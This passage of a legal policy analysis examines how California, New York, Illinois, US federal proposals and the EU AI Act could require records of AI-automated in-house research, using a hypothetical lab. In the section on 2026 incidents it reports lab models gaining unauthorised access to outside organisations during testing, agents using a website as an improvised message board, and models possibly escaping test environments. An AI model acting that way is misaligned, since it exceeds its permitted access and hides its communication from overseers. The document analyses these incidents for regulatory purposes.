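The last three rows cover most of what an investigator would need to trace a fault from model B back to model A. The laws do require developers to keep for five years some documents they could otherwise destroy, such as the unredacted version of anything they publish. This preserves a fuller account of how the lab views its risks, but not the 4,000 experiments.

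The three legislatures chose to seek warning of disasters, and a summary is a reasonable way to get it if the developer has identified the danger. Research records, by contrast, let others find dangers the developer missed.

### The federal bill with the opposite gap

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act was introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. It would let officials request code, data and weights and investigate for themselves, whereas a quarterly summary gives them only the lab's conclusions. Kwon and Casper write that the bill also directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control.

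But the bill's sanctions apply only to models released outside the developer's custody, so Calder could withhold model A's code and keep using the model. Under SB 53, Calder would have to report model A's risks to the state even if no outsider ever used it, but could keep the code to itself. A legibility mandate for automated research would need to cover models used only internally, as the state laws do, and provide something like the federal bill's access to documents. No legislature has yet enacted both.

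### Research directed from California and done in Texas

Much of Calder's computing is in Texas. SB 53 does not mention location, which raises the question of how far one US state may regulate work in another. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states or excessively burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

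The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's Proposition 12. The measure, which voters passed in 2018, bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California buys about 13% of the country's pork and produces very little, so the rule mostly affects farms elsewhere. Two farming organisations argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

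All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in his opinion that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere. Income taxes lead some people and companies to move, and environmental laws influence where manufacturers build. The earlier cases the farmers relied on were about states protecting their own businesses from competition, and the farmers had accepted that Proposition 12 treated Californian and out-of-state farms alike.

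The farmers also argued that the costs to interstate trade outweighed the benefits to California. They lost that argument five to four, and the five justices in the majority did not agree on their reasons. The four dissenters, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the farmers had plausibly described a substantial burden and should have had the chance to prove it. A future challenger with stronger evidence of cost might do better.

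*Ross* gives the most support to a rule tied to sale. California could require any lab that sells a model to Californians to keep records of the research behind it, wherever that research took place, much as Proposition 12 regulates how pigs are housed for pork sold in the state, wherever they are raised. A lab would argue that its burden is heavier, because a pork producer can set aside some farms for California while a legibility rule could slow research across the lab's whole business. But storing logs costs little, and a court would have trouble calling that burden excessive.

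A rule tied to the company's presence is legally different. If California required Calder to document experiments that its managers direct from San Francisco and its computers run in Texas, the state would be regulating a local company's decisions as well as work elsewhere. *Ross* did not decide such a case, but its reasoning makes it harder for Calder to win just by pointing out that the chips are in Texas.

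A lab with no staff, offices, computers or customers in California could probably resist the state's rules. The justices distinguished Proposition 12 from the law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), an Illinois statute that directly regulated share purchases between people with no connection to Illinois. New York avoided this problem by limiting the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Courts would have to decide how far California's rules reach.

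Lawmakers estimate that the three states together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring calls their laws "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). That is roughly true for what large developers must publish, but less true for in-house research with a tie to only one state, where Calder's duties would still depend on which law applied.

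### The December 2025 executive order

*Ross* makes courts less likely to strike down state laws when Congress has not legislated. It does not protect those laws if Congress overrides them, and the federal government has been trying to displace state AI laws since 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, told officials to identify burdensome state laws, and linked some federal broadband money to the outcome. But JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself override any state law, and a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. One expected ground for such lawsuits is that these laws interfere with interstate commerce, the kind of argument that *Ross* made harder to win.

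Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Separately, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed efforts by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, to override state AI laws.

New York finished its law three months after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that at the end of November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was still contesting the federal moves and arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state law. The order has not removed the duties in the state laws, but it has made those laws' future less certain, which a lab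 may consider when deciding how much to invest in compliance.

### Congress and a single federal rule

Only Congress can settle the matter quickly, and it failed to do so twice in 2025. That summer, the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from the tax and spending bill. In November, Republican lawmakers tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

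The most detailed proposal came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would override some state laws (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026), which could include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

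The draft would replace those laws with similar rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft closely follows them on frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost a lab up to $30 million, far more than the maximum penalty for a single violation in any of the three states. The draft also adds a revenue threshold to the definition of "frontier developer". As a result, a low-revenue lab that trains a frontier model, which must report critical incidents under the state laws, might have no duties under the federal draft.

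On the view that hosts can set the rule, a federal law is attractive because the United States hosts both Calder's headquarters in California and its computers in Texas, so the same rules would apply if work moved between them. But states could no longer experiment. New York's office could not extend its reporting rules to automated research, and Illinois might lose its audits if the federal law had no equivalent. Policy analysts quoted by Broadband Breakfast warned in April that federal rules could become a maximum level of protection when they should be a minimum.

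Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, weighs these effects in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges that its sweeping override of state AI laws would make it do more harm than good as it stands, and he wants Congress to fix it. That judgement depends partly on what the states would otherwise do. A national law with larger fines would improve legibility if every state stopped at risk summaries, but the override would do much more harm if one of them went on to require research records.

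### Anthropic's condition for an override

President Trump has urged Congress to pass a law that would supersede state AI rules. In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

Even under a rigorous federal law, the states' remaining power would depend on how Congress worded the clause overriding state law. A state could still require records that Congress had not considered if the clause displaced only state duties that matched a federal one, but not if it displaced every state law on frontier models.

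Congress has been slow to choose. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will not end the mixture of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

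## Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois expressly mention internal use. The EU AI Act does not, so lawyers have to infer from its more general wording whether it covers a model like Calder's model A, which nobody outside the company has used. If it doesn't, Calder could keep its Dublin office and European customers and do its most important research with model A without having to tell the EU anything about the model.

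The most detailed analysis is Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal paper from Apollo Research. Pistillo calls the question open but concludes that the Act probably covers most in-house use of advanced AI in the EU, apart from a narrow exemption for scientific research. The Act's wording supports this fairly well when a lab's European staff use the model but much less when they don't, and the lab decides which staff have access.

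### Systems, models and the key provisions

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained program. A system combines a model with other parts that let it act, such as an interface, software tools and permission to run code. Calder's agents are systems built on model A.

The Act covers an AI system once someone places it on the market or puts it into service, but it covers a general-purpose model only once someone places it on the market.

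| Provision | Key words | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" | Covers providers wherever they are based, but for general-purpose models mentions only placing on the market |
| Article 2(1)(b) | "located within the Union" | Covers deployers in the EU, whoever built the system |
| Article 2(1)(c) | "used in the Union" | Covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU |
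| Article 2(6) | "sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Exempts systems and models built and used only for that |
| Article 2(8) | "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" | Excludes earlier research, testing and development |
| Article 3(10) | "in the course of a commercial activity" | Defines making available on the market, whether paid or free |
| Article 3(11) | "for own use in the Union" | Includes a provider's own use in the definition of putting into service |
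| Article 3(63) | "research, development or prototyping activities" | Leaves models used for these before they reach the market out of the definition of a general-purpose model |
| Recital 25 | "product-oriented research" | Separates this from scientific research |
| Recital 97 | "purely internal processes" | Treats a model inside its provider's own working system as on the market, with an exception for some in-house use |

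### Four routes to coverage

Pistillo's most natural argument for coverage starts from the words "for own use in the Union". The Act defines "putting into service" as a kind of "supply" but does not define "supply", which other EU product rules use to mean making something available. A company that gives its own staff access to its own system could therefore be supplying that system to itself. The provider can be foreign, and no payment is required. If Calder lets its Dublin engineers run experiments with model A's agents, it has arguably put those agents into service in the EU.

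The meaning of "in the Union" is less clear when the engineer is in Dublin and the computers are in Texas. In Pistillo's example, a developer gives staff in its EU offices access to an in-house system, so the users' location is decisive. A lab could argue that the location of the machines should decide instead, and the definition does not rule that out.

Another argument for coverage is that in-house use counts as making the system available on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines this as supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo points out that commercial activity need not mean a sale. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation defines it to include use in the trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose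 models list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market.

This reading would help a regulator because it covers general-purpose models directly. But few people would say that a tool that never leaves a company is on the market. Pistillo shares this doubt and adds that the reading would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Dublin engineers' access to model A might satisfy this reading, but Calder would have a good chance of persuading a court otherwise.

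Calder may also be covered as a deployer. The Act's definition of a deployer doesn't restrict the kind of use or the system's origin. A Dublin engineer who asks model A's agents to test a training method is using an AI system for Calder in the EU. The definition is easy to meet, but applying it would help a regulator little, because the Act requires much less of deployers than of providers, and its requirements for deployers have little to do with how a model was made.

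The broadest basis for coverage is Article 2(1)(c), which applies when a system's output is used in the EU. Recital 12 describes output as including predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and research results fit that description. Pistillo gives the example of a lab that runs an in-house research system outside the EU and shares the results with its European staff, who use them. If Calder's agents in Texas recommend a training method and the Dublin team adopts it, the Act could cover the agents even though nobody in Europe has logged in to them.

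### How an in-house model could count as on the market

An AI system can fall under the Act without its company having to keep many records. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, which do not include AI research. The duties to document a model's training and assess its systemic risks apply to general-purpose models. Calder could therefore concede that the Act covers its agents as systems and still leave nearly all its research undocumented, unless the Act also covers model A.

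Calder's lawyers would argue that the Act doesn't cover models used only inside a company. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for systems, so the provider of a general-purpose model comes under the Act only by placing it on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the term "general-purpose AI model". On a plain reading, model A is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, however capable it is.

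Pistillo's reply relies on recital 97. When a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". In Calder's case the reasoning would run as follows:

1. Calder trains model A. The Act does not yet cover it.
2. Calder connects model A to its code, its experiment tools and its computing clusters. The result is an AI system.
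3. Calder gives its Dublin engineers access to this system for their work, which puts it into service for own use in the EU.
4. Under recital 97, model A now counts as placed on the market, and Calder owes the duties that apply to general-purpose models.

An in-house model would stay outside the Act only if nobody had built it into a working system. Pistillo thinks this is rare, because a model that cannot run code or use tools is of little use for automating research. If in-house general-purpose models were exempt, the Act would cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. Pistillo concedes that legislators could have intended something like this, since the duties for general-purpose models are generally lighter than those for systems.

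The weak point in this argument is that it depends on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot override it. Pistillo uses that principle against recital 109, which seems to give scientific users of AI a wider exemption than the Act's articles do. A lab could use the same principle against recital 97 and argue that Article 2(1)(a) has already settled when the Act covers a general-purpose model. A court would have to decide whether recital 97 explains "placing on the market" or expands it.

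Recital 97 also helps the labs by stating that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. Pistillo notes this line but does not factor it into the paper's conclusion. It deserves more weight because both conditions are relevant to automated research.

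Whether the exception protects Calder depends on how much model A contributes to model B, which Calder plans to sell. If model A only tidies up code, Calder could fairly call it inessential. If model A designs and runs the 4,000 experiments that produce model B's training method, it is hard to see how Calder could have provided model B without it. The exception therefore covers less as AI does more of the research. It would be much more useful to a lab that sells nothing, since such a lab has no customers for whom an internal process could be essential. The condition about people's rights could still matter for that lab, for example if its agents handled outsiders' personal data.

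The same line limits the Commission's example of a model used for internal processes. The Commission cannot have meant every such model, because recital 97 exempts some of them.

### Scientific research and product research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Pistillo reads "specifically" and "sole" strictly, so that a lab cannot rely on the exemption for a model that it also uses for customer support or plans to sell. Recital 25 confirms that using an ordinary AI system for research does not make it exempt.

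The harder case is a model that a lab trains and uses only for AI research. The exemption would depend on whether improving AI models counts as "scientific" research, which the Act does not define. Recital 25 deals separately with "product-oriented research", which suggests that the two are different, but the Act does not define that term either.

Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction between scientific research and product research and exempts scientific research from some requirements. REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. It defines product research as any scientific development related to making a product or developing a substance further. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency describes scientific research as laboratory-scale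 work, and lists trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production as examples of product research.

Pistillo draws two tests from this, based on the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model to behave badly so that researchers can study the fault counts as scientific research under both tests. So does much of the work on how a model's internal computations produce its answers. For example, OpenAI trained models similar in design to the long-outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero so that researchers could follow their computations more easily. Improving how efficiently a lab uses its chips, or finding a training method that fixes faults in current systems, would be product research.

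| Calder's work | Scale | Purpose | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a tiny model to deceive, to see whether tests catch it | Small, contained | Understanding a fault | Scientific |
| Model A's agents compare 4,000 training methods for model B | Large | Building a product | Product |
| Agents study how large models learn, and Calder later uses the finding in model B | Large | Unclear at the start | Disputed |

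Scale and purpose are both unreliable tests of whether work counts as scientific research. Research can be very large. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, made with the Large Hadron Collider, had around 3,000 authors. The EU's privacy law says "scientific research" should be read broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and labs would certainly cite it. Purpose is also hard to settle, because a general discovery about how models learn may become the basis of the next product. Pistillo treats the chemicals law as a starting point and leaves open how much it should influence the AI Act.

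Two details of Article 2(6) could also help a lab. The exemption includes the "output" of an exempt system, so if Calder's research agents were exempt, the Dublin team's use of their results might not bring the agents back under the Act. The article also refers to "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo notes that this leaves open what happens when a lab builds a general-purpose model into a system made only for research, as Calder has done. Calder could argue that because the research system is exempt, it never puts a covered system into service, and so recital 97 does not treat model A as placed on the market.

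The strict reading still seems better, because otherwise a lab could exempt almost any model by putting it inside a tool made for research. But the wording does not rule out Calder's argument.

### Work done before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption does not cover everything a lab does in-house, because it applies only to work done on a model before anyone starts using it, and a model that staff rely on every day is already in use.

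Automated research makes this hard to apply because it is both development and use. When model A's agents test a training method for the unreleased model B, Article 2(8) excludes the work on model B but not the use of model A, which is already in service. The Act could therefore require Calder to assess the risks of model A's agents but exclude the experiments they run, because those count as development of model B.

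Pistillo also finds it unclear which activities come before use. A lab usually plans and tries out ideas, trains a base model, and then improves it with further training. Article 2(8) might exclude all of this work or only part of it. Under Recital 25, the exclusion ends when the lab puts the resulting system into service. In-house use often has no clear start, so Calder would have a lot of freedom to decide when it had put a system into service.

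The article's exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, meaning deliberate trials outside the laboratory. It is doubtful whether this exception covers a test that a lab meant to keep contained but that accidentally reached the outside world.

### If nobody in the EU uses the model

Most of these arguments apply only if someone in the EU uses model A or its results. Calder can prevent that without moving its headquarters or closing an office. On Pistillo's reading of the four routes, the outcomes would be roughly as follows.

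| What happens in the EU | Own use | Market | Deployer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin engineers run model A's agents | Covered | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| Dublin engineers only receive the agents' results | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Nobody there uses model A or its results, but Calder sells model B there | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if model B counts as model A's output |
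| Calder has no staff or customers there | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The difference between the top two rows matters most for records. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider puts a system containing it into service. If the system is for the provider's own use, Article 3(11) requires that use to be in the EU. If the Dublin engineers only read the agents' results, the output route may still cover the agents as a system, but nothing clearly makes model A count as placed on the market. Calder could avoid the duties for general-purpose models by withdrawing a few accounts in Dublin while still emailing the team the results.

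To escape the output route as well, Calder would have to keep the agents' results out of Europe, which is harder. The Dublin team could not use a training method the agents had found or code they had written. A lab with only a sales team in Dublin would lose nothing, but a lab with researchers there might move their jobs out of the EU. The EU would then lose the researchers and still not get any records.

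Once Calder sells model B to Europeans, a regulator could argue that those customers are using model A's output, since model A's agents wrote the training code and recommended the method. This argument goes well beyond Pistillo's example of results shared with European staff. A court might hesitate to accept it, because the same reasoning would bring a foreign carmaker selling in Europe under the Act for using AI to design a door handle.

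### What the Code of Practice requires before release

Even if the Act does not cover model A, it covers model B once Calder places it on the EU market. Pistillo distinguishes whether the Act covers in-house models from what a provider must do, before release, about a model the Act does cover. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice is fairly demanding about these pre-release duties.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. Under the Code, signatories do this "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model reaches the market. They go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code's list of sources of systemic risk includes the ability to automate AI research and development. If Calder signs the Code and plans to sell model B, it must assess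 before launch whether model B could speed up the design of its successors.

The Code also requires a report on each model. Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under Measure 7.3, the provider must also describe at a high level how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. Calder's report on model B should therefore show whether Calder is using model B to build model C, and whether it expects model A to help improve model B.

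These duties are the closest EU rules come to requiring that automated research be legible. But the requirement to describe a model's use in developing others covers only later models, so the report on model B would cover its work on model C. Model A's work on model B would appear, if at all, in a general account of how Calder developed model B. These measures don't require a list of the 4,000 experiments or the reasons for rejecting most of them.

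The lifecycle duties also apply only if the model eventually reaches the market. If Calder trains a model, learns from it and abandons it, that model never has a report unless the Act covers it as an in-house model. The Code binds only its signatories.

### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the OpenAI incident. Whether the Act covers in-house models had until then been mostly a matter for legal commentary, but it now bore on a real incident that had harmed outside organisations.

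In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts from that finding and argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since companies often use such systems only internally. Andrš wrote in September, after the EU amended the Act in July, so the amendments had not ended the debate.

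Other lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents because its research exemption covers testing, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Their argument concerns only testing, not all in-house use, so Andrš could still be right that the Act covers a model that staff use for their work, even if these lawyers are right that it does not cover a model under test.

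The disagreement may therefore depend on facts about the internal-only model. If OpenAI was still testing it and nobody relied on it, Article 2(8) gives the company a strong defence. If researchers in the EU were already using it for their work, the testing did not happen "prior to" the model being put into service, and the defence is much weaker. If researchers used it only in the United States, the Act might not cover their use at all. Access records and knowing what OpenAI meant by "research model" would help to answer this.

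### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, including the power to evaluate models before release, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that it now expected providers to have checked whether the rules applied to them and prepared their documents.

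In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

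A lab could fully answer these containment questions without describing what its in-house models were researching or why it chose those experiments. Even if the Commission establishes that the Act covers such models, its first use of the Act on in-house work would probably produce better records of security than of research.

The Commission could pursue the labs in two ways. It could argue that the Act covers the in-house models, which would require winning most of the arguments about own use and recital 97. Or it could rely on the lifecycle duties and argue that the labs failed to assess the risks of models they sell. The second argument is easier when the in-house model is an early version of a product than when it is a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission seems to be considering something close to the second argument, since sources quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU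 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

### Whether the labs had to report the incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported its best-known incident, which involved Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

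A second OpenAI incident shows how that could happen. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not sent the AI Office a formal report about the incident, which independent security researchers had made public. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. OpenAI said that its agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations. Euractiv adds that OpenAI had not reported another incident either, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

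The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appears to be the most serious of those known. But OpenAI may have judged correctly that the others fell below the threshold. In either case, the lab first judges its own in-house incident, and the AI Office can question that judgement only if it hears about the incident some other way.

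*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists what a company's report can contain, including failures of the measures meant to reduce systemic risk and patterns found in monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The most urgent cases, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, must be reported within two days. Companies first report what they know and record what is missing. The AI Office would learn something about ordinary in-house activity from data on near misses that it could not learn from a single failure, but it would receive that data only after an incident serious enough to report.

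### Where the case stands

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. Stanciuc, summarising that report two days later, writes that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had also asked whether the incidents affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

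A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, far more than the US states can impose. But the Commission would first have to show that the Act applied to what happened. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, so it might also dispute whether those powers extend to earlier conduct. If the Commission imposes a fine, either company could challenge it in the EU's courts, which would then have to decide whether the Act covers a model being tested inside a lab.

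## How free frontier labs are to move

How easily a lab can escape a mandate depends on which parts of the lab can move and what it would lose by moving them. Calder could take most of its in-house research out of the EU's reach by withdrawing a few accounts in Dublin. Escaping California or the United States would be much harder, because the company's managers and most of its chips are there.

A company can have its headquarters in one country and operate in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, records both locations. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. The pattern is reversed in Vietnam, with one position linked to its companies and four to operations on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither link gives a government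 control by itself. For research records, the headquarters country can question the people who made the decisions, while the country with the data centre can reach the machines.

### Where the labs and their chips are

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in California, and Microsoft and Amazon in Washington State. Most leading Chinese developers are in Beijing or Hangzhou. Mistral AI, the EU's best-known lab, is in Paris. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* totals the estimated computing power behind notable models by the developer's country, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

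Much less public data is available on research staff. The UK is the clearest case of a country with many researchers but no large lab of its own. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research organisation, is in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A British rule about conduct would therefore reach a good deal of frontier research, although American companies own the results.

Chip counts are better. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where chips end up, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. The Japanese bank MUFG has charted separate estimates based partly on Epoch AI's data.

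| Place | Chips acquired since 2022, by computing power (Epoch AI) | Frontier AI computing, 2025–26 (MUFG) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 75% |
| China | About 10% | 15% |
| EU | Part of the remaining 18% | Under 5% |
| UK, Gulf states and everywhere else | Part of the remaining 18% | About 5% together |

The first column comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and the second from MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). Neither gives separate figures for the UK or the Gulf, but on MUFG's numbers each must hold less than 5%. The American share is still growing. The US accounted for 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese site yam News. The site also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a much smaller share by performance, because many of its chips are weaker.

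The largest sites are even more concentrated. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres running or under construction in July. Data centres in general are more spread out. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the United States to have 56 of the world's roughly 111 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026. That is about half, compared with nearly three-quarters of AI computing.

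Europe's AI data-centre capacity is small but growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, with France holding the largest share. The forecast assumes that developers will finish most of their announced projects. It also predicts that the countries outside the United States, China and Europe, which include the Gulf states, will overtake Europe, with a share of around 11%. But Epoch AI judged in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

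Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A lab's experiments may therefore run in Norway on chips owned by a company in Seattle.

An EU rule that applied only to research done in the EU would reach less than 5% of the world's frontier computing. The EU's power over the labs comes from the labs' customers there, as Bradford's theory would predict. Unlike a country that only hosts data centres, California has the decision-makers, but many of the largest sites, such as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, are in other states. A US federal rule would cover both the headquarters and about three-quarters of the chips. To escape it completely, an American lab would have to change its nationality and replace most of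 its computing.

### What it would cost to move the company

Moving a headquarters on paper is fairly easy, but a rule based on conduct would still cover the researchers who stayed. If Calder asked its San Francisco staff to move to Abu Dhabi, those who refused could join a rival a few streets away. Losing the few people who choose the research questions would do the most damage, since AI agents have not replaced them.

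Computing is the most expensive thing to replace. Suppose Calder uses 1 gigawatt, a round number rather than an estimate for any real lab. That is half of all the AI capacity Europe is likely to have at the end of 2026. Calder could not easily buy a second set of chips. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing this year, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Rebuilding would also put Calder behind other labs. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would more than double during a year spent rebuilding.

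Long contracts also discourage Calder from leaving, because it would have to pay for its Texas capacity while it waited for the new site. But if Calder rents from one of the five big owners, that supplier may have data centres in several countries, and Calder might be able to shift some of its work abroad without breaking the contract. The contract therefore discourages a full departure much more than a partial one.

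Calder could leave the United States and keep its American shareholders, because foreign companies can list their shares in New York. Investors therefore tie it to the country less than they seem to. The move might save less tax than expected, though. Under US tax law, a company that reincorporates abroad generally still counts as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent and it has no substantial business in the new country. Calder would also have to explain to its shareholders why the move was worthwhile and get their approval.

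Government customers limit a lab's freedom to move more through their security requirements than through the money they pay. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Google and two other labs contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small beside the revenue of the largest labs. But before a company under foreign ownership or control can do classified work, it has to satisfy US officials that its owner cannot influence that work. A lab that moved abroad to avoid keeping research records would face more scrutiny from a customer that could already see some of its work.

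Together these costs roughly limit how heavy a home state's mandate can be before a lab leaves. A requirement to store logs is far below that limit. A rule that a person must understand every change might reach it, since the lost speed could hurt a lab more than moving would. Even then, Calder would first look for easier ways to avoid the rule, such as moving selected experiments.

### Chips under American licence

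The United States has leverage over labs wherever they are because it can restrict exports of AI chips. It restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, and in January 2025 the Biden administration went much further, issuing a rule that capped exports of AI computing power to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule a few months later, but a lab planning a move to the Gulf would have to consider that a future government could bring the caps back.

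Frontier labs cannot get enough computing power from suppliers outside American control. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Leaving the American supply chain would therefore hurt a frontier lab far more than complying with any legibility rule now in force.

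Smugglers do get chips past the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. (The H100 is an older chip that analysts use as a unit.) The estimates of smuggled chips range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In one set of trade records, China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion. But a lab with public investors and Western customers could not rely on smuggling, because it could not hide a gigawatt of unlicensed chips from its own auditors.

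Chip controls limit where a lab can get computing power but don't make its research legible. They support a legibility mandate only indirectly, by leaving labs fewer places to move.

### Models under Chinese licence

China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 apply to the technology itself. They would add 40 entries to the country's catalogue of controlled exports, 14 banned and 26 restricted, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Twenty-three of the entries concern AI.

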